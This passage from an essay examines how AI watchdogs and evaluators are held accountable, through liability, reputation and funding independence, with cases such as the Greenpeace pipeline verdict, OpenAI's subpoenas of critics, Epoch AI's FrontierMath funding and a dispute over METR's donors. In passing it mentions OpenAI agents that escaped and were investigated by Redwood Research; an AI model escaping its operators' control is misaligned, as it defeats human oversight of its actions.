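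Both studies found that ratings fell, as the model predicts. It is unsettled whether their quality also declined, and deHaan's measures come closer to what a rating is for. The sample that Dimitrov and colleagues used also can't show whether the Act prevented false reassurances, because no bond rated investment grade in it defaulted within a year.

The evidence is better that liability can make an agency withhold its ratings. Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new securities, so they refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for securities backed by loans froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. Excessive caution can also hurt third parties. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed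 and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating.

Rating agencies are more like evaluators than like monitors or advocates. They depend on fees from the companies they rate, and outsiders rely on their ratings. But three agencies control almost the whole American market, and all three can afford to pay large damages. They also issue thousands of ratings, which researchers can compare with later defaults. An AI evaluator may publish only a few reports a year, and no one can say how many of the systems it cleared were dangerous. It would probably respond to liability as the agencies did, but more strongly, because a single lawsuit could close it and it can more easily turn work down.

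### The verdict against Greenpeace

The largest recent award against a campaigning group shows how high liability can go. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company valued at $64 billion, sued three Greenpeace organisations over protests in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017 against its Dakota Access oil pipeline. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe began the protests because it feared for its water supply. The company accused Greenpeace of paying and training protesters, supplying equipment to block construction and publishing falsehoods. Greenpeace said it had little or no involvement, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026).

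In March 2025 a jury awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million. About $400 million of this was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff (Dubensky's *Judge Slashes Jury Damages in Greenpeace Case to $345 million* (2025)). Judge James Gion cut the total to $345 million, partly because he found the jury had counted some damages twice. He reduced the defamation awards from $250 million to $50 million but kept $149 million for harm on the ground, according to the radio station KSJB. He entered the judgment in February 2026 and refused a new trial on 2 November. Greenpeace is now appealing to the state's supreme court (KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026)), and Energy Transfer has objected to the reduction.

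Part of the sum was for trespass and blocked construction, which are not speech, and an organisation that only publishes reports about AI companies would not face those claims. The defamation awards are more relevant, and $50 million would ruin most AI watchdogs. The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in 2024, so $50 million is more than 600 years of its income.

The trial had the main features of accountability: a claim under existing law, more than three weeks of evidence and a right to appeal. Greenpeace argues that it wasn't fair, because the local economy depends on the energy industry and someone had sent residents mailers hostile to the protests before the trial. Gion answered that every juror had sworn to be impartial. If Greenpeace is right about the jury, the punishment could have been a way to get rid of a critic, even though it came under general rules. The state supreme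 court may decide whether the trial was fair, but Greenpeace has had to spend years defending itself before it could appeal.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI imposed legal costs on its critics without suing them. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the consumer group Ekō, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

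OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk or another competitor was behind the groups it subpoenaed. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding. He called the subpoena a routine step to establish who was paying for the campaign, which was a reasonable thing for OpenAI to want to know.

The demands went much further. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the nine requests to Encode. Several concerned links with Musk or Meta. Others were for the name of every funder, the date and amount of each gift, and all documents about OpenAI's governance or SB 53, a California law, which Encode had helped write, on transparency at large AI companies. The Midas Project had to respond to similar demands, although it had taken no part in the lawsuit. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, said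 complying would in practice have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

The recipients called OpenAI's subpoenas intimidation. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his door at dinner time, and that Encode, which has three full-time employees, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Ekō had already told OpenAI that it campaigned against Musk and got over 70% of its funds from small online donations, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

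The litigator Ray Seilie defended OpenAI, arguing that a company bent on harassment could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day, and that requesting only documents suggested a sincere search for links with Musk. Kwon said that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate. Both points fairly describe litigation between large companies, but a nonprofit with one employee needs a lawyer before it can negotiate at all. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

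In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and Meta's possible role in it, ruling that those subjects had to wait (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The court had allowed some inquiry into them but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". Encode refused to hand over its private communications and sent OpenAI an objection. Calvin said that OpenAI never replied, and the period for gathering evidence then ended.

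Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for, but the subpoena still harmed his organisation. When he tried to buy insurance against legal costs, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project could therefore lose its protection against future lawsuits even though nobody had shown that it did anything wrong. This is a reason to doubt that insurance would make greater liability bearable for small watchdogs.

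The questions about Musk's money were a legitimate attempt to hold the nonprofits accountable, particularly Encode, which had chosen to take part in the case. Most of the other requests amounted to pressure. No accepted standard requires critics to show a company their correspondence with lawmakers about a bill that would regulate it. The requests also imposed legal costs without any adverse judgement, so an honest group had to pay for a lawyer just as a front for Musk would have. OpenAI may have sincerely believed its theory about Musk, but that would excuse only the requests that tested the theory. It would have been fairer to ask each group for a sworn statement about money from OpenAI's competitors, and to ask a judge for more only if there was reason to doubt the answer.

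### Protection for critics and researchers

Laws against SLAPPs, such as the California statute that CCDH used against X, are meant to reduce the cost of defending true speech. If a judge strikes a claim under that statute, the plaintiff normally has to pay the defendant's legal fees. In the model, this lowers *d* without excusing accusations that a plaintiff can prove false.

Such laws can also keep misconduct hidden. In California state courts, a motion to strike generally suspends the exchange of evidence, so the developer in the false-alarm case might lose before it could obtain the email showing that someone at the monitor doubted the spreadsheet. A judge can allow limited requests for evidence for good cause, and should do so when the developer has a specific reason for suspicion, such as the other company's name on the file.

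The protection also depends on where the plaintiff sues. Most American states have such a law, but North Dakota doesn't, and Energy Transfer sued in state court there after a federal judge dismissed an earlier lawsuit (Free Malaysia Today's *Court orders Greenpeace to pay US$345mil to US oil pipeline company* (2026)). Because these laws are aimed at lawsuits, a nonprofit that receives a subpoena in someone else's case usually has to object or ask the judge to cancel it, often at its own expense.

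A European Union directive goes further by letting a target in the EU seek compensation there for an abusive lawsuit brought elsewhere. Greenpeace International, which is Dutch, was the first to use it. Two weeks before the North Dakota trial, it asked an Amsterdam court to declare the American litigation a SLAPP and award it costs and damages. National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the state's supreme court ruled 4 to 1 that Greenpeace must not use the Dutch case to argue that the North Dakota lawsuit lacked foundation. Gion's order in August also barred Greenpeace from seeking money that would offset the verdict. The judgment therefore still stands against Greenpeace, though it may yet recover something under the directive because it can still sue over the dismissed federal case.

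AI companies can sue researchers who test their systems without an invitation for breaking the terms of service, or can close the researchers' accounts. In 2024 a group of scholars proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to do either to people who test in good faith. Many speakers at a workshop that October supported the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, said that existing protections for people who test software should explicitly cover testing for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

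A safe harbour needs conditions, and those conditions would hold researchers to a standard. Software researchers have customary rules about whom to tell of a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI researchers had no equivalent. A safe harbour could protect researchers who reported a flaw to the developer and waited a fixed period before publishing, without covering the evaluator who gave a model's design to a friend. Since 2024 the largest gains in access have gone to evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose and signed contracts with, and those contracts do not help researchers whom neither company chose.

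### Liability for describing the work falsely

Legislators could impose liability without discouraging honest verdicts if they penalised watchdogs for making false statements about their work. An evaluator knows which tests it ran, even though it cannot be sure that a system is safe, so it could avoid the penalty by describing those tests accurately. The rule would not give it a reason to exaggerate danger or withhold a verdict.

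Under this rule, the evaluator of the water-treatment agent would be liable if its report implied that it had followed its full plan, but SecureBio would not be, because it disclosed that it had run short of time. A monitor with one unconfirmed spreadsheet could still publish, but it would have to say that nobody had checked the spreadsheet, and the hospital might then have waited before cancelling its contract. An advocate would be liable for falsely declaring that it took no money from a company's rivals, if the law required a declaration.

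Companies shouldn't have a general right to sue over such statements, because they could use it to make watchdogs pay the same legal fees as any other lawsuit would. It would be safer to give the right to people who have been physically injured, and to a public authority that could reject weak complaints before the watchdog had to hire a lawyer.

Even this rule would work only if somebody discovered the lie. The director who removed the finding about the activity log could sign a statement that nothing important was missing, and nobody would challenge it unless one of the evaluator's staff told an outsider.

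## Accountability through reputation

A watchdog can lose the donors, sources, allies and reporters it depends on even if no court would punish it. Grant and Keohane quote a commentator who thought that *The New York Times*'s two top editors had to resign in 2003 because credibility is all a media firm has to offer. Credibility is also most of what a watchdog has to offer.

### What misconduct can cost

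Reputation holds a watchdog accountable only if somebody discovers its misconduct, somebody reports it, enough people believe the report, and some of them withdraw their support. The process can fail at any step. A researcher who notices that the watchdog skipped a test may say nothing, or a reporter may find the story too technical. Supporters may dismiss the report as company propaganda, and a foundation that believes it may still renew the grant because the watchdog's other work is good.

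A simple formula gives the expected loss. Let *q* be the chance that the misconduct comes out, *a* the share of supporters who care enough to leave, and *V* the value of all the watchdog's support. The share should be weighted by how much each supporter contributes, since one foundation may matter more than a thousand small donors. The expected loss is then

*q* × *a* × *V*.

If *q* is 0.2, *a* is 0.3 and *V* is $10 million, the expected loss is $0.6 million. That deters misconduct worth less than $0.6 million to the watchdog, but not misconduct worth $1 million. To deter the latter, the chance of discovery would have to rise to a third, or the share of supporters who leave to a half.

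The formula leaves out conscience, which probably prevents more misconduct at watchdogs than any penalty does. Few people take a job at a small nonprofit to mislead the public. But accountability is supposed to work even when conscience fails, so the size of the penalty matters.

### Keohane's case for peers and public opinion

Keohane (2002), in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, argues that outsiders should hold NGOs accountable chiefly through their peers and their public reputation, partly because he rejects the alternatives. No world electorate exists to vote on an NGO, and international law is too undeveloped to do much. Making NGOs answer to intergovernmental organisations would put them under government control, and he considers independence from governments their greatest virtue.

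He also thinks that reputation suits the way NGOs work. An NGO has no army and usually no huge budget, so it needs other groups' help to achieve much, and it becomes ineffective if too many of them shun it. Its reputation with the public may matter even more.

The argument by elimination is weaker for an American AI watchdog, which courts and a state attorney general already oversee. But the worry about independence is just as strong, because a government that dislikes a watchdog's findings could use supervision to silence the watchdog.

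Keohane concedes that peer pressure and reputation are both "relatively weak mechanisms". He accepts this because NGOs are weak too, and he thinks even a fraction of the criticism that the United States faces would cripple any NGO's work. In their later paper, Grant and Keohane explain that the press, rival NGOs and donors ignore a weak NGO that raises too many false alarms. They add that an NGO's lack of formal accountability becomes a more serious problem once its credibility can survive false claims.

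In the formula, such an NGO has a large *V* but a small *a*. Suppose the watchdog in the example doubles its support to $20 million, but its supporters become so loyal that only a tenth would leave over a scandal. Its expected loss falls from $0.6 million to $0.4 million, even though it has more support to lose and can do more harm.

Evaluators may be approaching this position even without loyal supporters. AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors can choose from only a few experienced groups. A company might keep using an evaluator it no longer fully trusts because it cannot find another in time.

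### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

Greenpeace's false claim about the Brent Spar, the North Sea installation that Shell wanted to sink in 1995, shows what happens when a watchdog's mistake becomes widely known. Activists occupying the installation had lowered containers down vent pipes to sample its storage tanks. Oily sludge blocked the pipes to two of the tanks, and the sample from another came from an inlet rather than the tank, according to the apology to Shell quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995).

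Greenpeace first used figures from Shell's own documents, which put the oil on board the Brent Spar at 100 to 130 tonnes, as Koch, Krüger and colleagues (2005) recount in *Brent Spar und die Folgen*, a booklet published by Greenpeace Germany. A university laboratory then calculated that about 5,500 tonnes could be on board, based on material it thought came from inside a tank. Greenpeace's British office released the new figure on 16 June 1995, four days before Shell gave up its plan to sink the Brent Spar.

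Schoon (1995) reported in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* that the error came to light through Det Norske Veritas, the certification body Shell had hired to survey the installation. Greenpeace apologised in early September. Its head of science in Britain called the mistake minor, while the energy minister, Tim Eggar, said the media recognised that "they were conned".

In October DNV estimated that 75 to 100 tonnes remained, so Shell's figure of 53 tonnes had been too low, though much closer than Greenpeace's. DNV also investigated a sworn statement, supported by Greenpeace, that toxic waste had been hidden on board. It found no such waste, and the witness kept changing his story (Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995)).

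The mistake was public, so the remaining question was how many supporters would care. Greenpeace Germany, which led the campaign, took in 71.2 million marks in donations in 1994, 72.7 million in 1995 and 69.6 million in 1996. In 2004 it had a record 547,000 donors. These figures come from a Greenpeace booklet that defends the campaign. They don't isolate the effect of the mistake, because donors were also reacting to a famous victory over Shell. But even if the mistake caused the whole fall in 1996, it cost Greenpeace Germany only about 4% of a year's donations.

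Journalists were less forgiving. Koch and colleagues write that ten years later many journalists still vaguely remembered that something had been wrong with the campaign, and that regaining their trust would take years more. The historian Hacke (2023) writes that Greenpeace lost the faith of supporters as well as the media, particularly in Britain. She quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan, who judged that Greenpeace hurt its own brand more than Shell's. That is hard to reconcile with the German donations unless people in the two countries reacted differently, which they may well have done, since German drivers had boycotted Shell while the British government had backed it.

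Greenpeace expanded its research department, wrote rules for taking samples, and required two laboratories to check measurements independently before publication. It attributes these reforms to internal shock and a sharper awareness that credibility was its main asset. So a reputational penalty can improve a watchdog's conduct even when few donors leave, if its staff fear losing journalists' trust.

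The case also fits poorly with the claim Keohane uses it to support, that NGOs cannot withstand many such incidents. Greenpeace evidently withstood this one, even though it had made other claims it couldn't support. The year before, it had advertised that radioactive discharges from the Sellafield nuclear plant would kill 2,000 people over ten years. Pearce (1996) reports in *Greenpeace* that Britain's advertising regulator concluded the group could not substantiate this. Millions of people nevertheless believed Greenpeace about the Brent Spar.

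### Whether donors react

Charity ratings offer a broader test than a single scandal. *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Prakash and Szper, 2011) compared donations to 90 nonprofits in Washington State from 2004 to 2007 with changes in their star ratings from Charity Navigator. Changes in ratings tended not to affect donations. In interviews, ten charities said they thought donors relied more on familiarity, word of mouth and a charity's visibility in its community.

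Laura Grant (2021), in *Does the introduction of ratings reduce giving?*, found that a charity's first rating reduced donations to it by 5% to 9% on average. Charities with the top rating of four stars lost nothing, while those with one star lost 12% to 14%. Grant could estimate this effect because the largest rating organisation had first rated the thousands of charities in her study at different times and in random order.

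The two results are compatible. A sample of 90 nonprofits could easily miss an effect this small, and a first rating gives donors more information than a small change in an old one. Changes may matter somewhat too. According to a study by Jennifer Mayo, summarised in Charity Intelligence's *Others' Research*, moving from three stars to four is associated with about 6% more in donations.

If a scandal drove away only as many donors as a one-star rating does, *a* would be about 0.13 rather than 0.3, and the expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $0.6 million to $0.26 million. But such ratings mostly measure how charities handle money, and a scandal is more vivid than a missing star. *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions* (Hornsey, Mangan and colleagues, 2020) also gives a reason to expect a stronger reaction, because it found that consumers react more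 negatively to ethical transgressions by nonprofits than by companies. *Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on such scandals, which covers apologies and governance as well as trust and donations.

Supporters can also find reasons to stay. ERNOP (2026), a European network for research on philanthropy, describes a survey that asked 415 German volunteers how they would respond to a fictional case of a board mismanaging funds. The researchers considered whether volunteers might excuse the conduct, condemn it but keep it separate from the organisation's good work, or let it change their view of the whole organisation. Only the last gives a supporter much reason to leave. Responses to a fictional scandal are weak evidence of what people do in a real one, but all three reactions are easy to recognise in arguments about watchdogs.

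Most donors do not look for information about charities, so they never get to judge a scandal. Only 3% claim to research charities before giving, according to interview-based reports cited in *Searching to avoid regret in charitable giving*. In that paper's online experiment, participants who knew they would later see how the charities ranked did much more research than the others and gave to better charities, without giving less.

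AI watchdogs tend to depend on a few foundations, whose staff are paid to look into grantees. That makes *a* less predictable, because a foundation that supplies nearly all of a watchdog's money can ruin it after a scandal or leave it almost unharmed. Epoch AI gets nearly all its money from one foundation, and it has been through a scandal.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems for testing AI, which more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. The announcement did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problem set. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its model o3, which scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2.0% (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The same day, Epoch added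 a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to OpenAI's role in Epoch AI's benchmark. The post said that many contributors had not known about this role, and that most people had expected the problems to stay private to Epoch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, however, states that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch planned to hold back so that it could test models independently.

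Critics on the forum complained that OpenAI could use the problems to compare many experimental models and steer its research, even if it never trained a model on the answers, while its competitors couldn't. They also said that some contributors had probably hoped to help the public see dangerous abilities coming, and might have refused to help a company develop them. Others objected only to the secrecy, not to the money or the access.

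Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and a reader told him to get that in writing. He also referred to the set of problems held back from OpenAI as if it already existed, but readers found a comment in which Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it.

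Epoch then conceded in its formal statement that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The critics had no power to demand documents, but they gradually got a fuller account by comparing what different people at Epoch had written.

In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding of its FrontierMath benchmark only to contributors who explicitly asked, and that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' results on the benchmark. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch committed to own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and tell contributors and the public who is paying. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of global trends, now tells readers of its FrontierMath data that OpenAI funded the benchmark.

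Epoch's main donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving, kept funding it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that the foundation gave $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the scandal, and another $22.7 million in October 2026. In total, it has supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists an amount. OpenAI also remained a client, and in 2026 Epoch worked with it on an audit of the FrontierMath data.

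This was still accountability, though mild. The contributors were entitled to an explanation, Epoch accepted the standard it had broken, and its best-known product lost some of its authority. A donor that sees an organisation admit a mistake and change its rules has little reason to ruin it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the evidence appeared in a public paper, the critics understood the subject, and Epoch would need mathematicians for its next benchmark. An evaluator that writes confidential reports for a company's board may never face such critics.

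### Supporters who like the misconduct

When the public is divided, exposing a monitor's misconduct can attract supporters as well as drive them away, but the formula includes only the losses. A monitor that falsely accuses an unpopular AI company may lose $3 million from supporters who value accuracy and gain $4 million from people who admire the attack. Exposure then leaves it $1 million better off, so a higher chance of discovery makes the misconduct more attractive.

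Greenpeace's finances show how strong the temptation to exaggerate can be. In mid-1994 its membership and income were falling and its leaders were trying to dismiss staff. A year later, its Brent Spar campaign and protests against French nuclear tests had transformed its prospects. Pearce concludes that Greenpeace "exists by spectacular campaigning" and collapses quickly without headlines. Such an organisation risks more by failing to attract attention than by exaggerating.

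A campaign may harm people who are not part of its audience. Keohane cites a campaign against seal hunting, initially promoted by Greenpeace, that damaged the livelihoods of indigenous hunters in the Arctic. Greenpeace's members, mostly well-off people in rich countries, learned about its policies largely from Greenpeace itself. Keohane worries that NGOs will satisfy such members with symbolic gestures and neglect the values they claim to promote.

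AI watchdogs have a similarly divided public. People who think the companies are reckless may see a watchdog's correction as proof that it gave in to pressure, while people who think watchdogs want to stifle the industry will not have believed the watchdog in the first place. Neither group's reaction depends much on whether the watchdog checked its evidence.

Other watchdogs might be better judges of a watchdog's work, because its errors cost them money too. *Collective reputations*, which used data on 3,120 charities from 1993 to 2008, found that donations to a charity rise and fall with the ratings of its peers. A careful watchdog therefore has a financial reason to criticise a careless one, but also a reason to keep quiet and hope that nobody notices the errors. Membership codes can make it harder to keep quiet.

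### Accusations against the innocent

A false scandal can damage a watchdog as much as a true one, which weakens the reason to behave well. Suppose a dishonest watchdog has a 0.2 chance of a damaging scandal and an honest one has a 0.1 chance, because its enemies sometimes invent accusations. With *a* at 0.3 and *V* at $10 million, the dishonest watchdog expects to lose $0.6 million and the honest one $0.3 million. Misconduct therefore adds only $0.3 million to the expected loss. If accusers were equally likely to succeed against both, neither watchdog would have a reputational reason to be honest.

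A watchdog's reputation can suffer before anyone proves wrongdoing. OpenAI's subpoena of The Midas Project was enough to deter insurers. A public campaign against a watchdog, such as the one against METR in September 2026, can worry donors and allies long before anyone has checked the charges.

Shell faced this problem over the Brent Spar, and DNV largely solved it. DNV had no stake in the dispute, could go aboard, and published results that slightly embarrassed both sides. But it finished its inventory four months after Shell had given in.

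An accused evaluator would need a peer to inspect its test records, which may contain the tested company's secrets. If the company refuses permission, the refusal keeps an honest evaluator from clearing its name and gives a dishonest one an excuse for withholding the records. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing with the company in advance on an outside reviewer who may see the records in a dispute.

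### The five cases

Reputation works fairly well as a check on the false alarm. The developer has a strong incentive to expose the mistake, and the monitor has published a correction, so people will almost certainly learn of it. The monitor has only four staff and depends on reporters to quote it, and those who repeated the story about hospital records will be wary next time. The Brent Spar case suggests that donors may forgive it sooner. The developer does not recover any of its $30 million in either case.

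The monitor's correction could itself damage its reputation. Koch and colleagues observe that it was Greenpeace's apology that drew attention to its false figure. If admitting a mistake hurts a monitor's reputation more than staying silent, the next monitor may not correct its own. Reporters and donors should therefore penalize the monitor for failing to check the spreadsheet but give it credit for the correction, although it was rather slow at three weeks.

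The false reassurance would hurt the evaluator's reputation only after 40 people had fallen ill. Reporters would look for a cause, and one of them might compare the evaluator's test plan with its report. Water companies would then stop trusting its reports, and developers would have no reason to commission them. But until someone falls ill, a developer in a hurry may prefer an evaluator that skips tests.

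The advocate with the hidden funder has little to fear from its other donors. Even if exposure were certain and all of them left, it would lose $1 million, half of what the investor gives. It would lose far more if legislators stopped trusting it, because the investor is paying for a law and has no use for an advocate whom legislators refuse to meet.

The dropped finding might have a 0.02 chance of being discovered, since the company and the evaluator both want it kept quiet. With the earlier values for *a* and *V*, the evaluator's expected loss is $60,000. In return, it keeps a year's access, without which it may have no work to publish, and improves its reputation with the company. In this case, reputational incentives favor the misconduct unless a member of staff is willing to disclose it.

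The leak angers a small audience that can do the evaluator's organisation serious harm. Every AI company with secrets cares whether evaluators keep them, so *a* is close to 1 among the companies that grant access. If the developer discovers the leak and tells the other companies, the organisation could lose its access everywhere. A false rumour could do the same, since the other companies would have trouble checking it and little reason to take the risk. The organisation would bear most of the loss, while the person who leaked the design might take a job at the rival.

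## Independence from companies and funders

An evaluator can lose a company's goodwill by leaking its secrets or by reporting something the company would rather keep quiet. The fear of losing access therefore discourages leaks, but it may also discourage evaluators from reporting unwelcome findings, which is why people want them to be independent.

An evaluator is independent of a company to the extent that its findings would be the same whatever the company wanted. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what the evaluator would have written in other circumstances, so outsiders have to look for ties that give the evaluator a reason to please the company. Such ties are imperfect evidence, since a researcher who owns shares in a company may still assess it fairly, and one who owns none may go easy on it to avoid an argument.

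Independence is different from accountability. A watchdog with a large endowment and no need for access would be very independent, but nobody could do much if it published nonsense. Independence from the company under test doesn't guarantee fairness either. In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, Curi reported. Each lab would be independent of the rival it reviewed, but would gain if that rival had to withdraw a product.

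When an evaluator wants to please a company, its favourable reports become less believable. Suppose one system in five has a serious flaw, and an evaluator's tests catch nine flaws in ten and never produce a false alarm. If the evaluator publishes everything, a system with a clean report has about a 2% chance of being flawed. If it omits half the flaws it finds, that chance rises to about 12%. Its critical reports remain just as believable, because an evaluator that wants to please a company has no reason to invent flaws.

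### Four ties that can bias an evaluator

The plainest tie is payment. A company that pays for an evaluation and dislikes the result can hire somebody else next time.

Funding can also be indirect. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may give them to a foundation that supports evaluators. Even if the donor never reads an evaluator's report, the foundation will have less to give away if the shares lose value.

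Personal and career ties between watchdogs and AI companies are common because few people understand the most advanced systems, and many of them have worked together. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR has to compete with soaring pay at the leading AI companies because it needs to hire people who might otherwise work there. Researchers who may later apply for jobs at a company have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

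An evaluator also depends on companies for access. Even if it is well funded and its staff know nobody in the industry, it can't examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records unless the company lets it.

Each kind of tie needs its own remedy. A ban on company money does not address the conflict of interest that arises when a staff member is married to a company employee. A researcher who owns shares in a developer can withdraw from evaluating it, but her withdrawal does not solve the problem if her employer depends on that developer for access.

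### Three funding policies

METR takes no money from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, or donations made at their direction. A company therefore can't threaten METR's salaries by cancelling a contract, and its employees can't fund METR in its place. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens" and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes named this free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives and said that several companies provided it even when METR was not evaluating their models.

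Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in larger and better-established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a client can't add a gift to the agreed fee. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

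These rules deal well with crude bribery but not with repeat business. An auditor who is paid the same fee whatever the findings can still have a better chance of another contract if they are favorable. The rule on financial interests also wouldn't obviously cover a researcher who hopes for a job at the company.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes audits of AI companies. It accepts gifts from the companies' employees but not from their executives, who are best placed to use a donation on the company's behalf. Ordinary employees may want tougher scrutiny of their employer than its executives do. But they often own shares, and a large group of them would share an interest in the company's value. AVERI does not sell verdicts on particular models, so the more likely danger is that it would favour audit standards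 that suit the companies.

METR once had a similar policy. According to Barnes's post, it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. The current ban is easier to check and defend, but it also excludes engineers who are worried about their own employer and want to pay someone to examine it.

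I would not rank the policies by strictness alone, because refusing one kind of money increases the need for another.

Evaluators that turn down company money depend on donors, and many of the donors who care most about AI are rich because of AI. The foundation Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

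### The dispute over METR

Two days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He alleged that METR depends, through a chain of foundations, on Anthropic's success, and called for a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not assess whether the post's claims were true.

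The alleged chain starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic. It runs through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving. The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others.

| Alleged link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna gave Anthropic shares to a foundation | Forbes reported the gift, and Moskovitz confirmed that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" | Documented |
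| The shares are most of Good Ventures' assets | Its latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but does not name Anthropic | Unproven |
| Good Ventures supports Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures is its founding partner, though the two are legally separate and Berger says the shares did not go to Coefficient | Documented |
| These foundations fund METR | METR's published list of donors names neither, but the list is incomplete | Unproven |
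| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies | Denied, and Bass's post offers only the chain itself as evidence |

Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion, which is what 0.8% of Anthropic would be worth at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. But Forbes gave 0.8% as the most the foundation might hold. At Bass's figure, the shares would make up about 45% of Good Ventures' assets if the tax filing counted them at an earlier estimate of $500 million and nothing else has changed, or about three quarters if it already counted them at $7.7 billion. Good Ventures may therefore depend heavily on Anthropic in either case.

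The link to METR matters most but has the weakest evidence. METR names pooled funds among its donors, and money from Good Ventures could reach it through one of them without appearing under that name, though this is only a possibility. Funding for other organisations is much better documented. Coefficient supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's donations, and it has given $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass accuses of spreading alarm about AI. Tarbell acknowledges the funding but says that donors do not control its reporting.

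METR's own list also shows a more direct link to Anthropic's investors than the one Bass described. It includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. It also includes Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by Eric Schmidt, who invested in the same round. METR doesn't state on that page how much either source gave, so readers can't tell whether the money is important to METR.

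Even if the funding chain were complete, METR would have a fairly small financial reason to protect Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic shares make up 45% of a foundation's assets, the foundation supplies a quarter of METR's money, and it cuts all its grants in proportion when its assets fall. A report that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would then cost METR about 1.1% of its funding, or $0.8 million of the $71 million it raised in six months. A donor angered by a report is a greater threat to METR than a fall in Anthropic's share price, because METR would lose a quarter of its money if the foundation stopped funding it.

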